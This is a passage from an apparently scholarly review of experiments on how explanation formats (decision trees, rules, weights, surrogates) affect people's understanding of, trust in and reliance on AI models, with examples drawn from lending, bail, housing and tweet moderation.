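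Hase and Bansal had already found that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped them. Tambwekar and Gombolay's result goes further, because simplified text got the best ratings for usefulness but was one of the two formats that led to the fewest correct predictions.

Letting each user pick a favourite format has the same weakness. Tambwekar and Gombolay recommend adapting explanations to the person, but they also report a later experiment by Andrew Silva and colleagues comparing two ways to do this. When the system balanced people's preferences against their performance, they wrongly went along with the AI less often than when it followed their preferences alone.

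### The tree's advantage may depend on programming experience

Participants rated their own experience with computer science on a four-point scale, and only 46 of the 231 reported having any. Experience changed how the formats compared, both in what people could predict and in what they liked.

Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text. For these people, the tree's advantage over the text shrinks by 2.16 points on the score and, according to the 2022 account, by 1.01 questions on correct predictions. These figures don't show that they predicted the car better from the text than from the tree.

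These reductions are almost as large as the advantages. The researchers don't say which group their headline estimates describe. If they used people with more experience as the reference group, subtracting the reductions gives the following results.

| Estimated advantage | People with more experience | People with less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tree over simplified text, correct predictions out of four | 1.26 | 0.25 |
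| Tree over template text, correct predictions out of four | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Tree over simplified text, score | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| Program over simplified text, score | 1.41 | −0.02 |

The published uncertainties fit this reading, since they are wide for an experiment with 231 people but about right for a comparison within a group of 46. If the reading is correct, the finding that trees beat text comes mostly from about a dozen experienced people per format. For everyone else, the differences between formats are small enough to be chance.

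This would also make the result easier to reconcile with other experiments. Siu and colleagues also found no significant effect of format on accuracy. People did much better with trees in Slack's experiment, but the alternative there was a page of arithmetic rather than a description of the same tree in words.

Experience had a similar effect on the ratings. The more experience people had, the smaller the lead of either text over the program in perceived usefulness. Experienced people also found the program relatively easier to use and had a better attitude towards it. This is unsurprising, since programmers read if-else statements every day and many other people find them hard to follow. Kambhampati and colleagues' condition that symbols must mean something to the reader seems to apply to an explanation's layout as well as its vocabulary.

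The evidence still has limits. Participants rated their own programming experience, and the researchers suggest using a short test instead. Experience also wasn't randomly assigned, so the experienced group may have differed in education or in patience with diagrams. The tree may well be better for an engineer debugging a car, but a bank can't assume it is better for loan applicants.

### Why trust in the car may not have changed

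Participants answered questions about whether they trusted the agent and found it reliable and trustworthy. The format made no significant difference to their answers, although there were clear differences for predictions and usefulness. This result doesn't rule out an effect on trust.

Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that participants weren't immersed enough. The survey took about 18 minutes on average, and participants watched only a few short clips of a simple animation, with nothing to lose if the car crashed. Lee and See define trust as involving something at stake, so the questionnaire may have measured something closer to a first impression.

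Another possible explanation is that people who trusted the car equally in every format were responding sensibly. All four formats correctly described the same driving policy, and drawing a policy as a tree doesn't make it safer. Understanding the policy better could justify more trust or less, depending on whether the policy is good, and the researchers didn't ask participants to judge that.

The video may have mattered more. People who saw the car succeed had a better attitude towards the agent than people who saw it crash. The 2023 preprint lists trust among the measures that the video didn't affect. In the 2024 version, Tambwekar and Gombolay say that success appeared to be important for trust, but that they can't conclude this because the data didn't meet the assumptions of their test. If the effect is real, it fits Shen's argument that people base trust on a tool's behaviour. It would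 also suggest that first impressions can mislead people, since both videos showed the same policy and one minute of driving is very little evidence.

The experiment didn't measure reliance. Participants predicted the car's actions but never had to decide whether to let it drive or take over.

### From a trained agent to a readable tree

People wrote the policy in this experiment, whereas most policies that need explaining come from training. Tambwekar and colleagues describe a way to train a policy that can later become a readable tree. They start with a "soft" tree, in which each question has a graded answer instead of a plain yes or no:

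$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - c)\big)$$

Here **x** is the list of inputs, such as positions and speeds, **p** gives each input a weight, and *c* is a threshold. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and α controls how sharply that number shifts between the two. If *D* is 0.7, the "yes" branch counts for 70% and the "no" branch for 30%. Small changes to the weights then lead to small changes in behaviour, which lets the agent improve gradually by trial and error.

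A soft tree is hard to read because every question can involve every input and the agent follows all branches at once. The researchers therefore harden the tree after training. They make α so large that every answer becomes yes or no, then keep only the input with the largest weight in each question and the most likely action at each ending.

Hardening can change a tree's decisions. Suppose the soft tree checks whether the first input plus half of the second is greater than 1. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is 1.1, so yes gets more weight than no. The hardened tree checks only whether the first input is greater than 1, so the answer is no. Tambwekar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hardened trees can perform as well as the originals, but two policies can perform equally well and still act differently in some situations.

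The hardened tree is a faithful explanation if it is the version that drives the car, because it is then a transparent model. If the soft tree keeps driving, the hardened one is a surrogate, and Rudin's objection applies. Participants didn't face this problem, so we can't tell from their answers how people would respond to a tree that sometimes misdescribes what the car does.

### Seven kinds of explanation for everyday questions

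Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. They recruited 286 people online and gave each of them one kind. Participants answered common-sense multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual robot.

One question described a hiker who likes cool weather, dislikes insects and heavy rain, and has allergies when flowers bloom, and asked which season suited her best. A decision tree might reach autumn by checking whether the weather is cool, whether flowers are in bloom, and whether it is too cold for a light jacket. A counterfactual explanation would give the second most likely answer and what would have to change for it to be right, for example that spring would suit her if she had no allergies. Both of these explanations are invented examples. Other groups saw weights for the details in the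 story, a sentence naming the most important detail, three similar past cases, a table with the probability of each answer, or the percentage of experts who agreed.

In this experiment, the explanations differed in content as well as format. The researchers wrote them all by hand, including explanations that supported the robot's wrong answers. The results therefore show how people respond to these types of explanation, but fidelity does not apply because there was no machine-learning model to explain.

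After the questions, participants completed the widely used trust questionnaire and a new 30-item survey about how well the robot explained itself. The table gives the average scores. Higher scores mean more trust or a better explanation.

| Explanation | Trust | Rated quality of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | 66.2 | 172 |
| Counterfactual | 64.7 | 177 |
| Sentence with the main detail | 63.5 | 170 |
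| None | 63.1 | 158 |
| Weights | 61.8 | 167 |
| Probability of each answer | 61.3 | 145 |
| Decision tree | 61.0 | 164 |
| Percentage of experts | 60.5 | 166 |

No kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than any other, or than no explanation. The decision tree, the only symbolic format, ranked second from last. It scored 2.1 points below no explanation, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way if the groups were about equal in size. A large gain in trust from trees is therefore unlikely, but a small gain or a moderate loss remains possible.

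The kind of explanation also had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took, or how often they accepted the robot's suggestions, whether right or wrong. The results on what people chose don't support Silva and colleagues' warning, near the end of the paper, that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on wrong advice.

The design may have hidden differences in trust. The researchers told participants that a different robot advised them on each question, and changed the robot's picture and name to match. People usually build trust in a system as they get to know it, which participants couldn't do when the robot kept changing.

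Two pairs of groups come closer to testing the effect of format. In the first pair, one group saw the weights and the other saw a sentence that shortened them to the main detail. In the second, one group saw a table of probabilities and the other saw a sentence that gave the table's top figure as a percentage of experts. People rated the percentage sentence significantly higher as an explanation than the table, although both might include the same figure, such as 85%. Trust was almost the same in these two groups. Their content still differed, because the percentage sentence left out the table's other three figures and attributed the top one to human experts.

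### Feeling convinced and being right

In Silva and colleagues' experiment, people who rated the explanations more highly also tended to report more trust (a correlation of .56). The researchers take this as confirmation that people find an explainable agent more trustworthy. But the correlation compares individuals, and some people may have given high ratings to everything. The researchers controlled which explanation people saw but did not control how good people thought it was.

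A fairer test is whether trust was also higher with the explanations that people rated better. Counterfactuals were rated 32 points higher than probabilities, the widest gap between any two formats. Trust was also higher with counterfactuals, by 3.4 points, but that difference could be due to chance. With about 36 people per group, the experiment was too small to settle whether better explanations cause more trust.

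On each question, participants also rated how well they understood the robot's reasoning and how much they agreed with it. People who said they understood the reasoning better tended to agree with it more (a correlation of .79), but were only slightly more likely to answer correctly (a correlation of .13).

When the robot's suggestions were wrong, people who saw a decision tree leaned towards agreeing with them on average (10.8), whereas people who saw weights or the sentence leaned towards disagreeing (−13.7 and −13.5). A tree's chain of true-or-false checks may make a bad conclusion look logical. If so, a symbolic explanation could increase people's trust in suggestions they should reject.

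This is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Silva and colleagues measured agreement with a single question, and for that reason put the result in an appendix. Their analysis also treated the roughly 1,400 responses as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave about five. This makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The trees also didn't lead people to accept significantly more wrong suggestions. Silva and colleagues infer from the averages that people may accept a wrong suggestion even when they disagree with it, possibly because the robot never sounded unsure.

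### Rules among other explanations of a loan decision

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared four kinds of explanation shown to people judging loan applications: if-then rules, similar examples, weights and counterfactuals. As in Silva's experiment, each kind gave people different information, so any difference in the results could come from the content as easily as from the format.

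According to the study's preprint, the kind of explanation affected how well people said they understood it, but only weights and counterfactuals clearly differed from each other. Rules were not clearly better or worse than the other kinds. In written comments, 12 participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, 11 praised the examples for being easy to follow, and 8 found the weights helpful. Participants chose what to mention, so the counts can't be used to rank the formats.

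One participant praised the explanation but found it hard to trust without knowing how the AI worked. This person distinguished the quality of the explanation from the trustworthiness of the system behind it, which are easily conflated in questionnaires. The comment resembles Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes.

To separate the effects of content and format, researchers have to vary both, for instance by showing a rule and a set of weights each as a chart and as text. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, studies how explanations affect users' understanding and trust, and treats the technique that produces an explanation and its presentation as separate choices. He concludes that no single technique suits all data and all users.

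## Experiments that compare transparent models with black boxes

Tambwekar and Gombolay gave every participant a full account of how the car chose its actions. Other researchers have compared people who can see how a model works with people who can't. Their results matter for Rudin's advice to use transparent models for important decisions, because that advice does little to help decision-makers if they work just as well, or better, with a black box.

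Most of the transparent models in these experiments were weighted sums, which are readable but not symbolic. The exceptions were a logical formula and a decision tree. The evidence therefore mainly concerns transparency, and it applies to symbolic explanations only if people treat visible rules much as they treat visible weights.

### Showing and hiding the same model

Replacing a black box with a transparent model usually changes the predictions too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues at Microsoft Research avoided this problem by showing only some people how a model worked. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the model's help.

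The model was a weighted sum. One version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight inputs, but the researchers built it so that its rounded predictions matched those of the two-input version on all but one of the test flats. Every participant saw all eight facts about each flat. Some also saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction.

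In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then worked through twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Suppose someone guesses that the model will say 1,000,000 dollars, it says 900,000, and the person settles on 850,000 for a flat that sold for 800,000. The researchers would record three numbers:

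- **Simulation error:** 100,000 dollars, the gap between the person's guess and the model's prediction.
- **Deviation:** 50,000 dollars, the gap between the model's prediction and the person's final estimate.
- **Prediction error:** 50,000 dollars, the gap between the final estimate and the real price.

People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did (p = .5). People would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model. The experiment had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, but it could have missed a smaller one.

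The experiment's closest measure of trust was how confident people felt that the model was right. People who saw the two weights were more confident than people with the eight-input black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't rely on the model more. The survey answers alone would have suggested that transparency helped slightly. The difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment, though the other main results did. In that experiment, 750 new people saw prices divided by ten, which made them closer to typical American ones.

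People did worst when the model had eight inputs and visible weights. In both experiments, this group was the least able to guess the model's predictions, deviated most from them and made the least accurate estimates of ordinary flats. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared in two separate samples.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured reliance by weight of advice. Participants priced every flat before they learned that a model existed, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Again, people shown the model with two visible weights moved no further towards its predictions than people shown the eight-input black box (p = .205). Another group saw the black box's predictions labelled "Human Expert", and the label made no clear difference either.

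A pilot for this experiment exposed a weakness in weight of advice as a measure. Participants saw the model's prediction after pricing each flat, and those who could see two weights soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had probably learned to use the weights themselves. Weight of advice measures only how far people move their estimates after seeing the advice, so it would have missed this kind of reliance. The researchers therefore changed the procedure. People might also learn to apply a short rule in this way, although Bin Rawshan's participants found a tree harder to use from memory than a set of weights.

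### Visible weights and missed mistakes

The researchers also included flats that the model was bound to get wrong. One flat had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model prices it $700,000 higher than a one-bathroom flat of the same size, because it adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom and ignores the number of bedrooms.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who didn't (p = .003 and p < .001). The flat was imaginary, so their exact error is unknown. The researchers also used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that flat, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model did best.

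This result is odd because the fault was visible in the weights. The researchers themselves chose the unusual flats by reading the weights and noticing how much the model added to the price for bathrooms. Reading the model helped people who were looking for its faults, but it didn't help people price a flat and may have distracted them from the flat itself.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. People may have been too busy with the weights to notice the odd layout (information overload), or they may have stayed close to a number they already had in mind (anchoring). People who could see the weights had just guessed the model's prediction fairly accurately, so the number they had in mind was much too high. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

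Showing the weights did no clear harm in the third experiment, where people had priced each flat before seeing the model. Either cause could explain this result. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, therefore left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Some participants also saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

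Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the bad predictions (p < .001 for both unusual flats). Anchoring on their own guesses can't explain this, since they hadn't made any. With the warning, seeing the weights made no clear difference, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the layout. The support is weaker for the more extreme flat, where people who saw the weights still tended to stay closer to the bad prediction (p = .101).

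A bank could adopt either remedy, by flagging unusual applications or by asking loan officers for their own view first. It is unknown whether a symbolic model would require either one. A two-line rule might leave loan officers more attention for the applicant than eight weights would, but even two weights caused problems. The researchers name decision trees and rule lists among the models that might give different results.

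### Measuring how much reliance is too much

The experiments on flat prices compared people with one another. To judge whether someone relies too much on a model, researchers also need a standard for how much a sensible person would rely on it, which depends on that person's prior beliefs. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared decisions made with a black box and with transparent models, controlling for people's prior beliefs and measuring their choices against rational behaviour.

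An invented example shows how such a standard can work. A loan officer thinks an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. A model that is right 80% of the time, for good and bad borrowers alike, predicts default. The model predicts default for 80% of people who would default and 20% of people who would repay, so its prediction divides the odds of repayment by four, from 7:3 to 7:12. The chance of repayment falls to 37%, and the officer should now refuse the loan.

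For an officer who began at 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, or 69%, so this officer should still approve. Refusing would be over-reliance, even if the applicant later defaulted. This arithmetic assumes that the officer and the model aren't using the same clues. A standard like this avoids judging people by how a single case turned out, which Fok and Weld object to.

Skirzynski and colleagues found that transparent models can lead people to rely on them more than is reasonable, and that the amount of over-reliance differs between models that researchers would consider equally interpretable. They conclude that transparency is currently counterproductive for appropriate reliance. The flat-price experiments support a milder conclusion, because showing people the model's weights did harm mainly on unusual flats and did no detectable harm when people had formed their own view first. Still,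 both teams found that transparency could make people less critical of a model, which is the opposite of what its advocates hope for.

Interpretability tools may hinder even experts. In a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) found that those with access to the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Practitioners may stop investigating once a tool appears to explain the model.

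### The same model as a formula and as a score

If people rely on equally readable models to different degrees, the way the models are written may be the reason. The same three researchers, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, tested this directly in *What do we even know about interpretability?* by presenting one model as both a logical formula and a points score. Only the formula is symbolic, since the score is a set of weights.

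The formula was in disjunctive normal form, which means groups of conditions joined by "and" within each group and by "or" between groups. A small invented lending model can show how such a formula can equal a score. Let *A* be "debt is above 40% of income", *B* "the applicant missed a payment in the past year" and *C* "the applicant has been in the job for less than a year". The bank refuses if

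$$(A \text{ and } B)\ \text{ or }\ (A \text{ and } C)\ \text{ or }\ (B \text{ and } C)$$

Now count each true condition as 1 and each false one as 0. The same bank could refuse if

$$A + B + C \ge 2$$

The formula's result is "refuse" when at least two conditions are true, because both conditions in at least one of the three pairs are then true. Otherwise, every pair contains a false condition, so the result is "do not refuse."

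| Conditions that are true | Pairs that are true | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Approve |
| Any one | None | 1 | Approve |
| Any two | One | 2 | Refuse |
| All three | Three | 3 | Refuse |

The two forms give the same decision for every possible applicant, but the formula can be harder to read. If the bank used five conditions and refused anyone who met at least three, the score would still fit on one line, while the formula would need ten groups of three conditions.

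Some formulas have no equivalent score of this kind. Take "(*A* and *B*) or (*C* and *D*)", and suppose each condition earns some number of points and the bank refuses at *t* points or more. *A* and *B* together must reach *t*, and so must *C* and *D*, so all four must total at least 2*t*. But *A* and *C* together must total less than *t*, and so must *B* and *D*, so all four must also total less than 2*t*, which is a contradiction. A logical formula can therefore express exceptions and combinations that a simple score can't, and a fair comparison of the two forms is possible only for some models.

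Skirzynski and colleagues found that people relied on the model more when they saw it as a score, and that their errors were more costly. The researchers then made the score look more complicated by using weights that weren't whole numbers. In the lending example, this might be

$$1.37A + 1.42B + 1.29C \ge 2.5$$

Any two conditions together reach 2.5, but one alone does not, so the decisions stay the same. People behaved much the same with fractional weights as with the formula.

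This suggests that people relied on the whole-number score because it looked simple, but it may also have taken less effort to apply. Fractional weights change both the score's appearance and the effort it takes, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

This is among the most direct evidence available on symbolic explanations, because the model stayed fixed and only its form changed. People relied less on the symbolic form and did less damage with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay's questionnaire had shown no clear effect of format on trust, but format may affect how people use advice even when it doesn't change what they report about the system.

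The result also seems to conflict with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where easier explanations reduced over-reliance. This is probably because a highlighted path let people check the answer, whereas an easy sum may reassure them about a decision without letting them check whether it is right.

### A scorecard against explanations of a black box

A bank can also keep its black box and add a post-hoc explanation, the practice Rudin objects to. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) tested this option against a transparent model on 400 people from a French consumer panel.

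Participants imagined that an AI had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. One group got no explanation. Another saw the points in the scorecard that made the decision. For the other two groups, a small neural network made the decision. One saw weights computed as Shapley values, a widely used method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The other saw counterfactuals, which showed how much the loan's amount or duration would have to change for the bank to accept.

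The scorecard and the network performed about equally well on the underlying data. John-Mathews also picked an application for which both models would get the same post-hoc explanation, so the groups wouldn't react to different reasons for the refusal.

Participants first rated how well they understood the algorithm, knew how to change their application, and could predict other decisions. They then answered two test questions on each topic. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and test scores from 0 to 2.

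| | No explanation | Scorecard | Weights for the network | Counterfactuals for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, rated | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding, tested | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Changing the outcome, rated | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Changing the outcome, tested | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting other cases, rated | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
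| Predicting other cases, tested | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw the network's weights felt better able to change the outcome than people with no explanation, but they scored almost the same on the test. They could see from the weights that the loan's duration had counted against them, but not what a different duration would do. People who saw the scorecard did much better on both practical tests. Wrongly feeling informed matters for trust because it gives an applicant less reason to ask the bank for more information.

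However, the test of predicting other cases was partly unfair to counterfactuals. Participants had to predict what would happen if the applicant had different property or more past approvals. The counterfactuals covered only amount and duration, while the scorecard listed points for every input. The scorecard's advantage may therefore come from giving people more information, which a bank could also do with a black box.

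Some of the correct answers were also counterintuitive. According to the algorithm, asking for 3,500 euros instead of 1,500 would have improved the applicant's chances. Common sense suggests the opposite, which probably explains why people without an explanation scored only 0.49. Explanations do well on a test like this when they correct a false expectation. That is a good reason to explain a model, but people don't have false expectations about every decision.

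The transparent model in this experiment wasn't symbolic either. John-Mathews also asked participants about trust, but the results table has no figures for it, so the study's clear finding is about understanding.

### A tree and a weighted sum in public services

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), did include a symbolic model. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group saw models that predicted which students would fail their final year, so a school could offer tutoring. The property group saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least 645,000 dollars, so a tax office could decide where to send its assessors.

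Each person worked with one transparent model (a decision tree or a linear regression, which is a weighted sum) and one black box, a random forest. Some people also saw weights for the random forest from SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. For each model, people predicted its output for one student or house, named the input that most affected its predictions overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was. The tasks did not require people to follow or override a model's advice.

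On both tasks, people did about as well with black boxes as with transparent models, but they found the transparent models more confusing (p = .004 in education and p < .001 in housing). In the housing group, rated understanding was also better for the black boxes (p = .014). The paper's discussion says that the two kinds of model didn't differ on any of the four measures, which contradicts these results.

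Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded people. Those who reported being confused did worse at predicting the output, except with the plain black box, which gave them the least to read. But people who find a task difficult may also report more confusion, so the comparison doesn't show that confusion caused the worse predictions.

Participants could make informed guesses about a black box's output because they all saw a list of how important each input was to the model and already knew the subject. A teacher who sees that first-year grades matter most can guess that the model will flag a student with poor grades. Slack and colleagues had prevented such guesses from subject knowledge by giving their inputs meaningless names. Bell's task is closer to real work, but it partly measures whether a model behaves as an experienced person would expect.

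Grouping the tree with the regression also hides a result that favours the tree, which appears in the paper's appendix, where each of the other models is compared with the tree. In the housing study, people predicted the tree's output better than the regression's (p = .002) and the plain black box's (p < .001). No other model was clearly better than the tree on this task in either study. The tree, a symbolic model, did well at the one task that resembles following a rule, which agrees with Slack's experiment.

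People did worst with the tree when they had to name the most important input. Of the 76 answers about the housing tree, 30 named one input, 24 another and 20 a third, whereas 71 of the 84 people with the regression named the same input. Importance is harder to read from a tree than from regression weights, which show it almost directly. Bell and colleagues report that people often picked the question at the top of the tree or one near the bottom. The top question comes first, but a different input may matter more overall if several later questions depend on it.

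The task was also confusing because participants saw one student or house but had to name the most important input for the whole model. Some instead named the most important input for that student or house.

Bell and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a public body would gain by using a black box. The best black box and the best transparent model differed by only 0.01 in the share of correct predictions, in both subject areas. Assessors have time to visit 25% of the houses, so the researchers also measured what share of the houses that each model placed in the top 25% really belonged there. The gap was larger on this measure, with 0.85 for the best black box and 0.78 for the best transparent model.

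This gap lends some support to their remark that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. But participants in the survey saw a random forest that scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree, rather than the black box that scored 0.85.

### Choosing the better of two models

Understanding a model should help people decide whether to use it at all. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by asking 796 people recruited online to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. They had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made the second less accurate in New York.

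Each person made ten choices and saw one kind of explanation throughout. Two groups saw the weights of transparent models, built with ridge and lasso, two standard versions of linear regression. A third group saw SHAP weights for black boxes. A fourth, the placebo group, saw random numbers presented as weights. All four kinds of explanation appeared in the same bar-chart format. The researchers used two sets of data, one with 19 numerical inputs and another with eight more inputs, most of them yes-or-no entries for categories.

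| Weights shown | Correct choices, 19 inputs | Correct choices, extra inputs | Correct choices, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Transparent model (ridge) | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Transparent model (lasso) | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP for a black box | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, people who saw the real weights of a transparent model chose no better than people who saw random numbers. The ridge weights helped slightly with 19 inputs, but with the extra inputs, people who saw them chose worse than those who saw random numbers.

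The placebo group saw random numbers but probably scored 60.2% by using another clue on the screen, each model's error on a single listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 inputs and six of the ten with extra inputs, almost exactly the placebo group's scores. Participants were instructed not to do this. If they did it anyway, the ridge weights may have distracted them from a crude clue that worked better.

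Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that showing fewer weights helped people choose, although people in the flat-price experiments predicted a model more accurately when it had fewer inputs. People's ability to predict a model is therefore a poor guide to whether they can tell that it is bad. To spot the Los Angeles model, participants had to know which weights were implausible for New York, and many may not have known enough about the market.

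The experiment didn't test rules or trees, since all four groups saw weights, but its placebo would be just as useful for testing them. Without a group that sees a meaningless rule, an experimenter can't tell whether people respond to a symbolic explanation's content or merely to its presence.

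## Experiments with explanations that misdescribe the model

In Dinu's experiment, people who saw random numbers presented as weights chose between models about as well as people who saw a transparent model's real weights. People may therefore not be able to tell when an explanation doesn't describe the model.

A surrogate can misdescribe its model by giving different answers or by giving the same answers for different reasons. Researchers have tested how people respond to both kinds of error, but only one of the experiments below used rules as surrogates. The others used weights, highlighted words or heat maps, so their results apply to symbolic surrogates only by analogy.

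### Rules that leave out race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a model for bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to include. The model used race and gender, ignored the other two, and was right on 83% of test cases. It was itself a set of readable rules, one of which classed Black men who didn't pay rent as risky.

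In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three surrogate rule sets. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and missed court dates included | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
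| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Most students who saw a surrogate without race and gender accepted a model that they would probably have rejected after reading its real rules. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning didn't prevent the mistake.

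Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is one person in eleven. The gap between the model and the last two surrogates is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, which is weak evidence that showing the facts that students wanted to see raised trust further. The students had also told the researchers earlier that race and gender were unacceptable, which may have made them look for those words.

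Everyone in this experiment read rules, so the symbolic form can't explain the differences in trust. The real rules lowered the students' trust in a model they had good reason to reject. Helping people reject such models is the use that Shen's argument leaves for readable models. Rules fitted to imitate the model could raise trust in it instead.

### Checking a rule against beliefs and against the model

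One rule in the third surrogate classed defendants as risky if they faced a felony charge, had missed a court date and had at least one previous arrest. Because the rule is readable, a law student can easily judge from general knowledge whether it gives a sensible reason to refuse bail, but can't tell from reading it whether the model uses it. Rules may even mislead readers more than vaguer explanations do, because a reader who has checked a precise claim and agreed with it may feel that they have inspected the model.

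A high fidelity score doesn't solve this problem, because Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can agree with its model on every case and still use different inputs. In an invented example, a bank's network refuses all applicants born abroad and approves all others. In the bank's records, everyone born abroad has less than five years of local credit history, and everyone else has at least five. The rule "if credit history is under five years, refuse" therefore matches the network on every record, with a fidelity of 1.00. The rule would lead an applicant born abroad with six years of credit history to expect approval, but the network would refuse them.

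Rudin's COMPAS example is the reverse case, in which a surrogate includes race although the model itself may not. Readers who distrust any model whose explanation mentions race would be right to distrust the bail model but might be wrong to distrust COMPAS.

Someone with access to the bank's network could test whether it uses birthplace by running it on pairs of applicants who differ only in birthplace. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a partial remedy with the six remaining students, who could explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that the remedy works, and it also relies on the reader thinking to ask about race.

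### Bias through an input that looks harmless

Checking even a fully accurate explanation for race and gender isn't enough. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected characteristic.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice when a model uses another feature as a stand-in for gender. Their 350 online participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a logistic regression. The researchers had trained it to be biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down graduates of women's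 colleges. About half of the participants in each version also saw the model's weights for each applicant.

People who saw the weights were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when gender was an input, but the weights made no clear difference to how fair people thought the model was when the college stood in for gender. In both versions, people who saw the weights approved fewer women than people who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's biased predictions.

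In the bail experiment, law students who saw race and gender in the rules said they wouldn't deploy the model. But participants who saw gender in the weights followed the biased advice more closely, even though they recognised the unfairness. These results don't contradict each other, because the bail experiment measured a stated attitude rather than reliance. Still, a bank can't assume that loan officers who spot a bias will correct for it.

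After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which colleges mainly women attended. In the college version, people who had this information alongside the weights were more likely to call the model unfair, and they also approved more women. Without the weights, information about both the bias and the colleges changed people's opinion of the model but not the gender balance of their decisions.

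### How much accuracy and fidelity each matter

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both accuracy and fidelity in one experiment. Participants imagined that they managed a company's social media and had to identify offensive tweets. They first judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again while seeing a model's predictions. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

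The three models were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. The 3% model was the same as the 97% model, except that it was trained with the labels reversed. Each model came with no explanation, with four highlighted words that had strongly influenced its prediction, or with four words highlighted at random. When the researchers gave a model only the influential words, it repeated its original prediction at least 97% of the time. With only the random words, it did so about three quarters of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire.

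| Explanation | Model right on 97% | Model right on 76% | Model right on 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Influential words | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Random words | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

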